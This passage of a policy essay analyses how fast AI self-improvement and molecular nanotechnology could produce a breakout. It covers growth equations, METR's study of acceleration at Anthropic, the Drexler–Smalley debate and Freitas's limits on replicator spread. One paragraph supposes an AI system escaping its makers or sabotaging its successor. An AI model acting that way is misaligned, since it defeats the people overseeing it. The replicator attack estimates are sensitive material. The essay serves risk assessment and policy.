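### Returns to research effort

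Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example the amount of useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × L^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour adds to research output. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input.

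Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if r is above 1, and stays constant if r is 1. If r is below 1, it falls even though the workforce keeps growing.

In the simple case where λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.89 if r is 1.2, 0.72 if r is 1.9, and 1.19 if r is 0.8.

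Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so the data do not rule out a slowdown in those subfields.

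Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, because software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about that often. On these figures, each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The table compares this result with the simpler cases. Except for Chan and colleagues' figures, the entries are calculated from the equation, using the same first doubling time of 4.5 months. All times are measured from full automation.

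| Assumption | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Twice today's pace after | Ten times today's pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, λ = 1 | 1.19 | Never (the pace halves after 24 months) | Never |
| r = 1.2, λ = 1 | 0.89 | 21 months | 37 months |
| r = 1.9, λ = 1 | 0.72 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Chan and colleagues' average, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 0.76 | 9 to 10 months | 17 months |

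The averaged value of λ, 1.40, is odd because Ord describes λ as at most 1, since researchers working at the same time tend to get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Keeping Chan and colleagues' ratio of λ to β but setting λ to 1 delays the tenfold pace from about 17 months to about 23. The acceleration would still be extraordinary, but its timing depends on more than r.

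The 17-month estimate may also be too long. The calculation begins at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand people. But the software may not have enough room to improve. At r = 1.2, it would have to become about a million times more efficient before progress was ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

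The estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years in which companies were also buying much more compute, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore not have happened without more hardware, which would make the estimates too high. They also leave out other factors, including improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, which could make them too low. Economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at the speeds in the table.

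### What could slow the loop

The equation above leaves out compute for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would compete for the same chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove the obstacle by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for both the experiments and the largest runs.

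Nobody has established whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and automated researchers might get better at it. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. This is probably the disputed point that most affects the forecast, and the companies have data that could help settle it.

Training takes time as well as compute. The largest runs can last three months or more, so a company that needed a new run for every improvement could complete only about four rounds a year. Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods can reach a given capability level sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

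Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If a tenth of a research project still proceeds at human speed while AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the whole project goes about nine times as fast. Speeding up the automated part further could never make the project more than ten times as fast. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. Their result depends on people automating the remaining tasks quickly enough, and there are no good data on which tasks those will be.

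A shortage of training data would affect some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test. AI research is partly like these fields, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology often requires slow experiments on living things, so AI might become superhuman at AI research long before it becomes superhuman at medicine.

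### When growth becomes explosive

In the standard equation, A reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. At r = 1.9, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all of them together take 16 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, but the result raises the question of where the equation stops describing the world.

Ord's answer concerns what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in stages about a tenth of a second long, because each increase has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up. In AI research, each stage could last months.

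A finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity, so capability could become infinite by a given date only if the system completed infinitely many rounds before then. The time each round takes would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for them all to fit. Ord's example is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI keeps doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on, so all the rounds would finish within four years. But if every round took at least, say, a week, capability would still be finite at any given date, however much each round achieved.

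Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that surrounds it, but they affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Better methods for the main training run take months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He therefore describes a plausible explosion in which growth is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. It accelerates as automation shortens the generation time, then settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time can't fall any further. Finally, it levels off as the technology nears some limit.

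(Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with Ho and Whitfill's. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point.)

A year of progress at ten times today's pace could do the damage governments worry about, even if progress never reaches an infinite point. Ord's analysis is more useful to them for showing what to measure. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A regulator could also set a minimum interval between generations. This would guarantee some time to examine each system before it helped build the next, but the jumps in capability between generations might still grow.

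### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had access to scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and records of algorithmic improvements, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

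METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the company had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. METR also considered the other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

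METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the 80 per cent is right, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant, which is weak recursion in Ball's sense.

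A single doubling of the pace does not show that r is above 1. If AI assistants made researchers twice as productive but brought no gains after that, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further. METR's finding on bottlenecks is more directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

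Outsiders have little chance to check that part. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would increase the risks METR was worried about. His concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who fears a race, but the public has to take METR's word for the conclusions that matter most to a forecast.

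### Whether the acceleration is real

The strongest reason for doubt is that the tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI companies can train their models on very similar tasks. Research also requires choosing questions worth asking and recognising which surprising results matter. METR acknowledges that the index might overstate the real improvement for this reason. It also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

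A finding that AI is improving "twice as fast" also depends partly on the scale of the index used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A capability index has the same problem, because nobody has shown that a one-point gain near the top represents as much progress as a one-point gain lower down.

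Models can also score higher with more computation for each answer. METR's finding on training compute does not rule out this explanation, because running a finished model takes separate compute. METR did have data on how much its agents spent on sample tasks, which should have helped it judge the effect. Even if extra computation explained part of the gain, the models could still do more useful research, but the company would need more chips to sustain the improvement.

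Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could explain why progress sped up, even if automated research contributed nothing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested different growth curves on four measures of capability by checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But reasoning models are a weaker explanation for a doubling over METR's baseline, because OpenAI introduced its first one in September 2024, only six months into the 19-month baseline period.

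Some sceptics looked only at released models and saw a one-off jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Zvi considers that a valid argument from the public data, but says the scores of unreleased models contradict it. Adding those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. These dates are close together, but they do not show whether each model helped build the next, so they do not measure Ord's generation time.

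Other evidence of a gain is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had analysed Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. Extra output speeds up progress less if researchers are waiting for compute.

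There has probably been some acceleration since late 2025, and AI assistance probably caused much of it. The evidence does not show that the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if people stepped back.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with the policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings but did not endorse her conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

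METR twice found fault with Anthropic's reporting on this subject. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that had too few participants and asked questions that were too coarse, and it overlooked that research could speed up substantially before full automation. In November, METR found that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anyone relying on Anthropic's public reports would therefore have had less warning than its internal data justified.

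It is also unclear how much would change if Anthropic agreed that it had crossed the line. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which analyzes the version adopted in February, identifies the most important commitments as regular risk reports, a published safety plan and opportunities for senior executives, the board and Anthropic's oversight trust to veto major advances in capability. Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so the threshold can alert people to a danger but does not oblige the company to stop.

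### What AI researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

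Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned compute as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that a few research ideas are far more valuable than the rest and that even experienced scientists struggle to recognise them in advance.

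The interviewees explained this split in several ways. One company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress proved false, and another considered academics less well informed than many politicians. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Company researchers themselves said that people who already believe in rapid progress often leave universities to join them. These explanations are all plausible, so the split is weak evidence for either side.

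The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews also ended just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds. Events since then have matched the participants' expectations about secrecy more closely. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and only four expected a public release.

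The researchers disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response. One argued that a precise limit, such as a test score, stops tracking the danger it is meant to measure, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Another worried that a limit would be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen raised the concern that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it.

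### Breakout times and response times

A tenfold pace is a rough stand-in for the irreversible result that defines a breakout. At that speed, a rival three months behind the leader would lack two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and might never catch up. On the assumptions in the table, this kind of breakout would come 14, 17 or 37 months after full automation, or not at all.

Much of that time would pass before the acceleration was obvious. In this model, for any r above 1, the pace doubles after five-ninths of the time it takes to grow tenfold. A government that waited for a clear doubling would have about seven and a half months left before the pace reached ten times its starting level on Chan and colleagues' figures, six months at r = 1.9 and sixteen months at r = 1.2.

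Detection has been slow so far. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025 but published its estimate thirteen months later, with the company's cooperation. Anthropic published lower estimates only a few weeks before METR did. The acceleration also surprised specialists. Zvi says that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

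Legislation takes at least as long. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect thirteen months later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came five years after Kennedy's warning. Chan and colleagues expect it to take years to establish legal and institutional safeguards against misuse of advanced AI.

Noticing the acceleration would take 13 months, and a law would take another 13 to come into effect. Those 26 months, which don't include the time needed to write and pass the law, are longer than the breakout time in two of the three cases where progress accelerates. At r = 1.2, 11 months would be left, which is little time to negotiate a law and almost none for a treaty.

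Governments would probably have to start drafting a law before full automation to have it in force by the time the tenfold pace arrives. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could, by mid-2028, complete research projects lasting several months. Benjamin Todd, in a forecast that Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures to plausibly near-full automation by the end of 2027. If Todd is right and the 17-month estimate holds, the tenfold pace would arrive around mid-2029, and a law that legislators start drafting now could be in force by then.

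The growth law gives no such margin before a loss of control. An AI system could escape its makers or sabotage its successor while progress was still at today's pace, and the breakout might take only days. New legislation would come too late. Only people already watching the system, with the authority to shut it down, would have a chance of responding in time.

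## Whether molecular nanotechnology is possible, and how fast it could spread

Outsiders can use AI companies' records to estimate how fast AI is improving, but nobody can make a similar estimate for molecular nanotechnology, because nobody has built even a crude assembler. Claims about its speed come from calculations about machines that exist only as designs. Some give a breakout time of less than a day, but they assume a kind of chemistry that researchers have demonstrated only parts of.

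### How an assembler would form a bond

An assembler's arm would hold a tool with a reactive molecule at its tip. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reproduces Drexler's example of a tool that adds carbon to a workpiece:

1. The tool ends in two carbon atoms joined by a double bond. The outer atom has spare capacity to form new bonds.
2. The arm moves this atom to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it attaches itself without needing a push.
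3. The arm twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond between the atom and the tool.
4. The arm pulls back and breaks the other half, leaving the atom on the workpiece.

The tool then needs a fresh reactive tip to repeat the operation. Drexler argued that holding the molecules in position would prevent most of the unwanted reactions that random collisions cause in a solution. He expected an assembler with well-chosen reactants to carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

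### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Chemists doubted this picture early on. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) quotes Robert Silby of MIT, who objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom, since lone atoms stick to almost anything, but might not have enough energy to release it. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally handle small reactive groups, with each reaction adding one or several atoms.

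Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made similar objections famous in *Scientific American* in 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves many atoms near the one being added. An assembler would need a finger to control each of them, and fingers made of atoms would be too thick to fit. His "sticky fingers" objection was that the atoms in a finger would bond to the atom it was carrying and not let go. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he concluded that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

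Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions in cells) and ribosomes (structures that build proteins) do precise chemistry without such fingers, and that his assemblers would not need them either. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place. The carbon tool also shows how an assembler might avoid sticking, because the twist weakens the bond to the tool before the arm pulls away.

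Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors and positioning devices to do chemistry without a solvent. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes.

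In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path as old bonds break and new ones form, and an arm that moves in only a few directions can't steer all of them. Drexler had said that engineers could change the reactants or choose a different product if a reaction went wrong. Smalley thought this would leave them with "a very, very short list" of reactions that worked.

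Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes need to be surrounded by water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in nearly dry organic solvents. But the example of enzymes does not show that a much simpler tool could do similar work in a vacuum. Drexler claimed that his analysis had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny, but that counts for less because nobody had built the machinery to test it. Neither man could say how many reactions would work reliably, or whether they would be enough to build another assembler.

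### What the National Academies concluded

The New Atlantis reported in 2004 that a version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill had called for an independent study of molecular manufacturing. The final version called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes, and manufacturers were already using it. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted to a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study of molecular manufacturing removed.

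The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, quickly concludes that molecular self-assembly is feasible. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

One difficulty it raised was error. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance that a product needing N steps has no faults is

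(1 − p)^N.

A machine that took 100 million steps to build, with one error in every million, would contain about 100 faults. To make 99 per cent of such machines perfect, the error rate would have to be about one in ten billion. Designers can tolerate more errors by adding spare parts or checking components before using them, and living cells also correct errors. But Drexler's design needs some combination of very low error rates and good repair, and Smalley objected that most reactions would go wrong.

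The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms. It calculated that if the smallest features in large-scale manufacturing kept halving about every five years, industry would reach that scale in about 40 years. Making large objects cheaply by molecular manufacturing would be much harder, because the machinery would have to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy. Drexler and others had argued on technical grounds that this was attainable, but the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency.

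The committee therefore asked for experiments to test the theory. According to the Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, it recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations that supply "ground truth for abstract models". It wanted them to identify the basic experimental steps and carry out small proof-of-principle studies. The review supported neither Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible nor Drexler's confidence that his calculations had established what assemblers could do.

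### Where atomically precise construction stands

Researchers had already taken some of those steps by 2006. A scanning probe microscope moves an extremely sharp tip over a surface and can push, pick up or release individual atoms. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used one to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. They removed the iodine from two small molecules, brought the remaining rings together and joined them. In 2003, researchers in Osaka achieved a very limited form of mechanosynthesis when they used only mechanical force to remove one silicon atom from a surface and put another in the gap.

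The most useful technique since then starts with a silicon surface covered by a single layer of hydrogen. The tip removes chosen hydrogen atoms, and other atoms attach to the exposed spots. In 2004, Australian researchers used this method to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. By 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing was using it to make an 11-qubit quantum processor. In 2017, a group at the University of Alberta showed that a tip could also correct a mistake by pressing a hydrogen atom back onto the silicon.

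Work on Drexler's kind of chemistry has moved more slowly. In 2025, a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that specially made molecules on a surface could repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope's tip. Removing hydrogen is one of the basic operations an assembler would need, because it prepares a site for a new bond. The team hoped to extend the method to other elements, but an assembler would need many such reactions in succession.

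Other researchers start from biology. DNA nanotechnologists choose sequences that make strands fold into a planned shape. They have built a robotic arm that swings in an electric field, and rafts that copy themselves when researchers supply ready-made pieces and repeatedly change the temperature and lighting. These structures usually position their parts to within a few nanometres, many times the length of a chemical bond. In 2017 a group in Manchester came closer to an assembler. They built a molecule whose arm could hold a reactive group beside either of two catalysts, so chemists could choose which of four products it made. The molecule worked in solution, and the chemists had to add reagents to move the arm.

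Protein designers can now make molecules that have never existed in nature. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and in 2025 his group described enzymes, designed with the help of AI, that carry out a multistep reaction. These are perhaps the most promising components for Drexler's later plan to start with molecular machines in solution and use them to build more capable ones. But each enzyme performs its own reaction, and an assembler would have to perform many reactions on command.

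Nobody has publicly demonstrated a set of positioned reactions broad enough to build complex machinery, or a molecular machine that can make all its own parts from simple chemicals. Scanning probes place atoms precisely, but they need a laboratory instrument to guide them and usually work in a vacuum, at one site at a time. Self-assembly makes trillions of objects at once, but with much less control over the chemistry. An assembler would have to combine a probe's precision with self-assembly's output.

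### Whether AI would shorten the path

Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could hasten atom-by-atom manufacturing, but this is a judgement about what much more capable AI might do and isn't based on a measured acceleration in the field. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a more concrete scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins. The mixture would form a primitive machine that accepts instructions and builds better machines.

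Part of that scenario now looks much less far-fetched. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, and other systems help to design new ones. AI can also approximate slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so researchers can examine far more possible reactions, which bears directly on Smalley's doubt about the length of the list. In 2020, German researchers showed that a program could learn by trial and error to lift molecules off a silver surface with a microscope's tip.

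The step from a protein to a machine that can take instructions and build its successor remains speculative. A calculation may leave out an unwanted reaction, and finding the mistake takes an experiment. AI could help choose better experiments and run them around the clock, but the reactions would still take time. How much time AI saves will therefore depend on how far researchers can trust the calculations, and evidence on that was already lacking in 2006.

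### From one replicator to 68 billion

If someone built a replicating assembler, it could multiply extremely fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's example from 1986. He estimated that a simple replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be conservative. Placing a million atoms a second, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

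Each copy would then start making copies of its own. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so one replicator would become

2^36 ≈ 68.7 billion.

If the replicators consisted mostly of carbon, all 68.7 billion would weigh about 1.4 milligrams, roughly as much as a few grains of sugar. If they kept copying themselves at the same rate, they would weigh a tonne about eight hours later, so someone who noticed the first milligram would have very little time to act.

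Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, where it would soon run out of material. Outdoors, it would have to find its own carbon and energy and survive much harsher conditions. The doubling time in his example applies to a well-supplied machine, so it is little help in estimating how long a replicator would take to consume the biosphere.

### Energy, materials and heat

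*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most detailed attempt to calculate the limits on how fast self-replicating machines could spread outdoors. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them down, one such machine and its descendants could convert all the carbon in living things into more replicators in about two hours.

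Replicators drifting at the average wind speed of about 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could reduce this to six hours. Scarce elements might also slow their copying. Existing designs contain much more sulphur than living things do, which could make copying take up to 41 times as long, although designers might find substitutes.

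Replicators would need energy, so they would probably attack living things rather than ordinary rock, which contains little usable energy and very little carbon. On land, biomass contains about ten times as much energy per square metre as sunlight could supply at most in an eight-hour day. But taking molecules apart and building new ones releases heat, so replicators that multiplied very fast would boil or burn their food.

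Freitas worked out this limit from the balance between the heat that reaches the Earth's surface and the heat it radiates into space. If E is the waste heat from the last round of copying, the shortest time that round can take is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

The first term in brackets is the heat that the Earth radiates at temperature T. R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. S is the heat arriving from the Sun. If the temperature cannot rise much, the difference between the two terms is small and the replicators have to work slowly.

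How fast self-replicating nanomachines could spread depends heavily on how much energy they waste. Freitas thought 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished product was realistic for early designs. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might reduce this to 0.1 megajoules, but Freitas knew of no design that could do it. Freitas's model starts from a surface temperature of about 8°C because it leaves out the greenhouse effect.

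| Surface temperature | Shortest last round at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest last round at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | About 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | About 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100°C | About 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that attackers would have to choose between speed and stealth. Fast replicators would produce heat that satellites could detect. To keep the warming to about 4°C, near the level he thought climate scientists would notice at once, replicators would need about 20 months to consume the world's biomass. Replicators slower than that might avoid heat sensors, but they would take many years, and plants would regrow some of what they consumed. To outpace that regrowth, they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year.

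The 20-month figure is probably too long, even on Freitas's own assumptions. He applies the 100 megajoules to the mass of the whole biosphere. But he estimates that only 23 per cent of that mass could become replicators, and only half of those would appear in the last round. If disposing of the rest released little heat, the last round would take a little over two months. Peter McCluskey argued in reply that destruction could spread about ten times as fast as the heat analysis suggests. He proposed calculating the limit from the least energy needed to disable living things, because an attacker would not have to turn them into replicators.

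Freitas also considered replicators that grow in the air, using carbon dioxide and sunlight. A single machine could multiply into enough of this "gray dust" to block the Sun in two days. Instruments that detected a 1 per cent drop in sunlight would give only three and a half hours' notice. Growth would then slow, because the machines would shade one another.

As a defence, he proposes a fleet of non-replicating robots towing very fine nets, which could sweep the atmosphere in about a day. The sweep would begin too late to prevent the darkness but might clear the air afterwards. It would require about 88,000 tonnes of robots, stationed in advance at a million sites. Detection would be of little use unless the defenders already had mature molecular manufacturing and had built something like Drexler's active shields.

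Freitas's analysis gives good reason to doubt the most extreme predictions, in which early replicators consume the biosphere in hours. It gives much less reason to dismiss the threat from an attacker who has more efficient machines or who only wants to kill. Freitas describes a two-stage attack in which replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves to do damage. In the second stage, defenders would have few advantages left beyond the preparations they had already made.

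### Factories without free-living replicators

By the time Drexler debated Smalley, he had moved from proposing free-floating assemblers to proposing factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a factory he designed in 1992 to make about a kilogram of product an hour from a solution of small organic molecules. One device sorts and orients the molecules. Ten stages of progressively larger machinery then join them into larger and larger parts until the product is about 20 centimetres across.

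In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that such factories could provide the benefits of molecular manufacturing without free-living replicators. Manufacturing is exponential if factories can make more factories. The machines inside could be fixed in place and depend on the factory for instructions, power and prepared chemicals. They would not need to be able to live off natural resources or mutate.

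The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, makes the same point by listing what a free-living replicator would have to fit into one tiny package:

- a way to travel through the environment;
- a shell to keep out ultraviolet light and unwanted chemicals;
- a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them;
- a metabolism that could break down whatever chemicals it found;
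- equipment to build new machines from the results.

A component that fell out of a factory would have only some of the last item, so it would stop working. Someone trying to build a useful factory is therefore very unlikely to make gray goo by accident. Freitas had reached a similar conclusion in 2000, arguing that a replicator able to eat the biosphere would need long and deliberate engineering.

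Phoenix and Drexler still wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, but they considered weapons a greater danger. Fixing a factory's machinery in place protects people from a runaway factory, but its owner could still use it to make and control large numbers of weapons. Those weapons would be easier to build than gray goo and would attract far more investment.

### What this does to breakout time

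A state with a working factory could have a very short breakout time. Suppose a factory weighs one kilogram and can make a copy of itself each hour, which is roughly the output of Drexler's design. After 20 hours, the state would have about a million factories, weighing a thousand tonnes in total.

The power supply would probably stop the growth sooner. At Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, each factory would use about 28 kilowatts, and a million of them would need about 29 gigawatts, close to Britain's average demand for electricity. A site with one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run about 36,000 factories. Starting from one factory, the state would reach that number in about 15 hours. The site could then make about 860 tonnes of products a day, enough for 860 million one-gram drones. With nearly reversible chemistry, the same output would take a thousandth of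 the power.

These figures assume that the factories work as designed, that the state has enough feedstock and that the weapon designs are ready. If all three are true, the state could have a large arsenal within days. That time is shorter than the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting the diversion of plutonium metal, and it leaves almost no time for diplomacy. The prospect of such a rapid buildup could also give a rival a reason to attack before the first factory was running.

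The breakout time would be much longer if a treaty prohibited the work leading up to the first factory. Drexler told Smalley that building one would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages, and researchers have completed only small parts of the earliest stages. Unless AI drastically sped up the work, a secret programme would probably need years to develop the reactions, tools and conveyors. Inspectors could use those years only if they recognised the programme while it still looked like ordinary research in chemistry, microscopy or protein design.

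## Whether a breach could be detected

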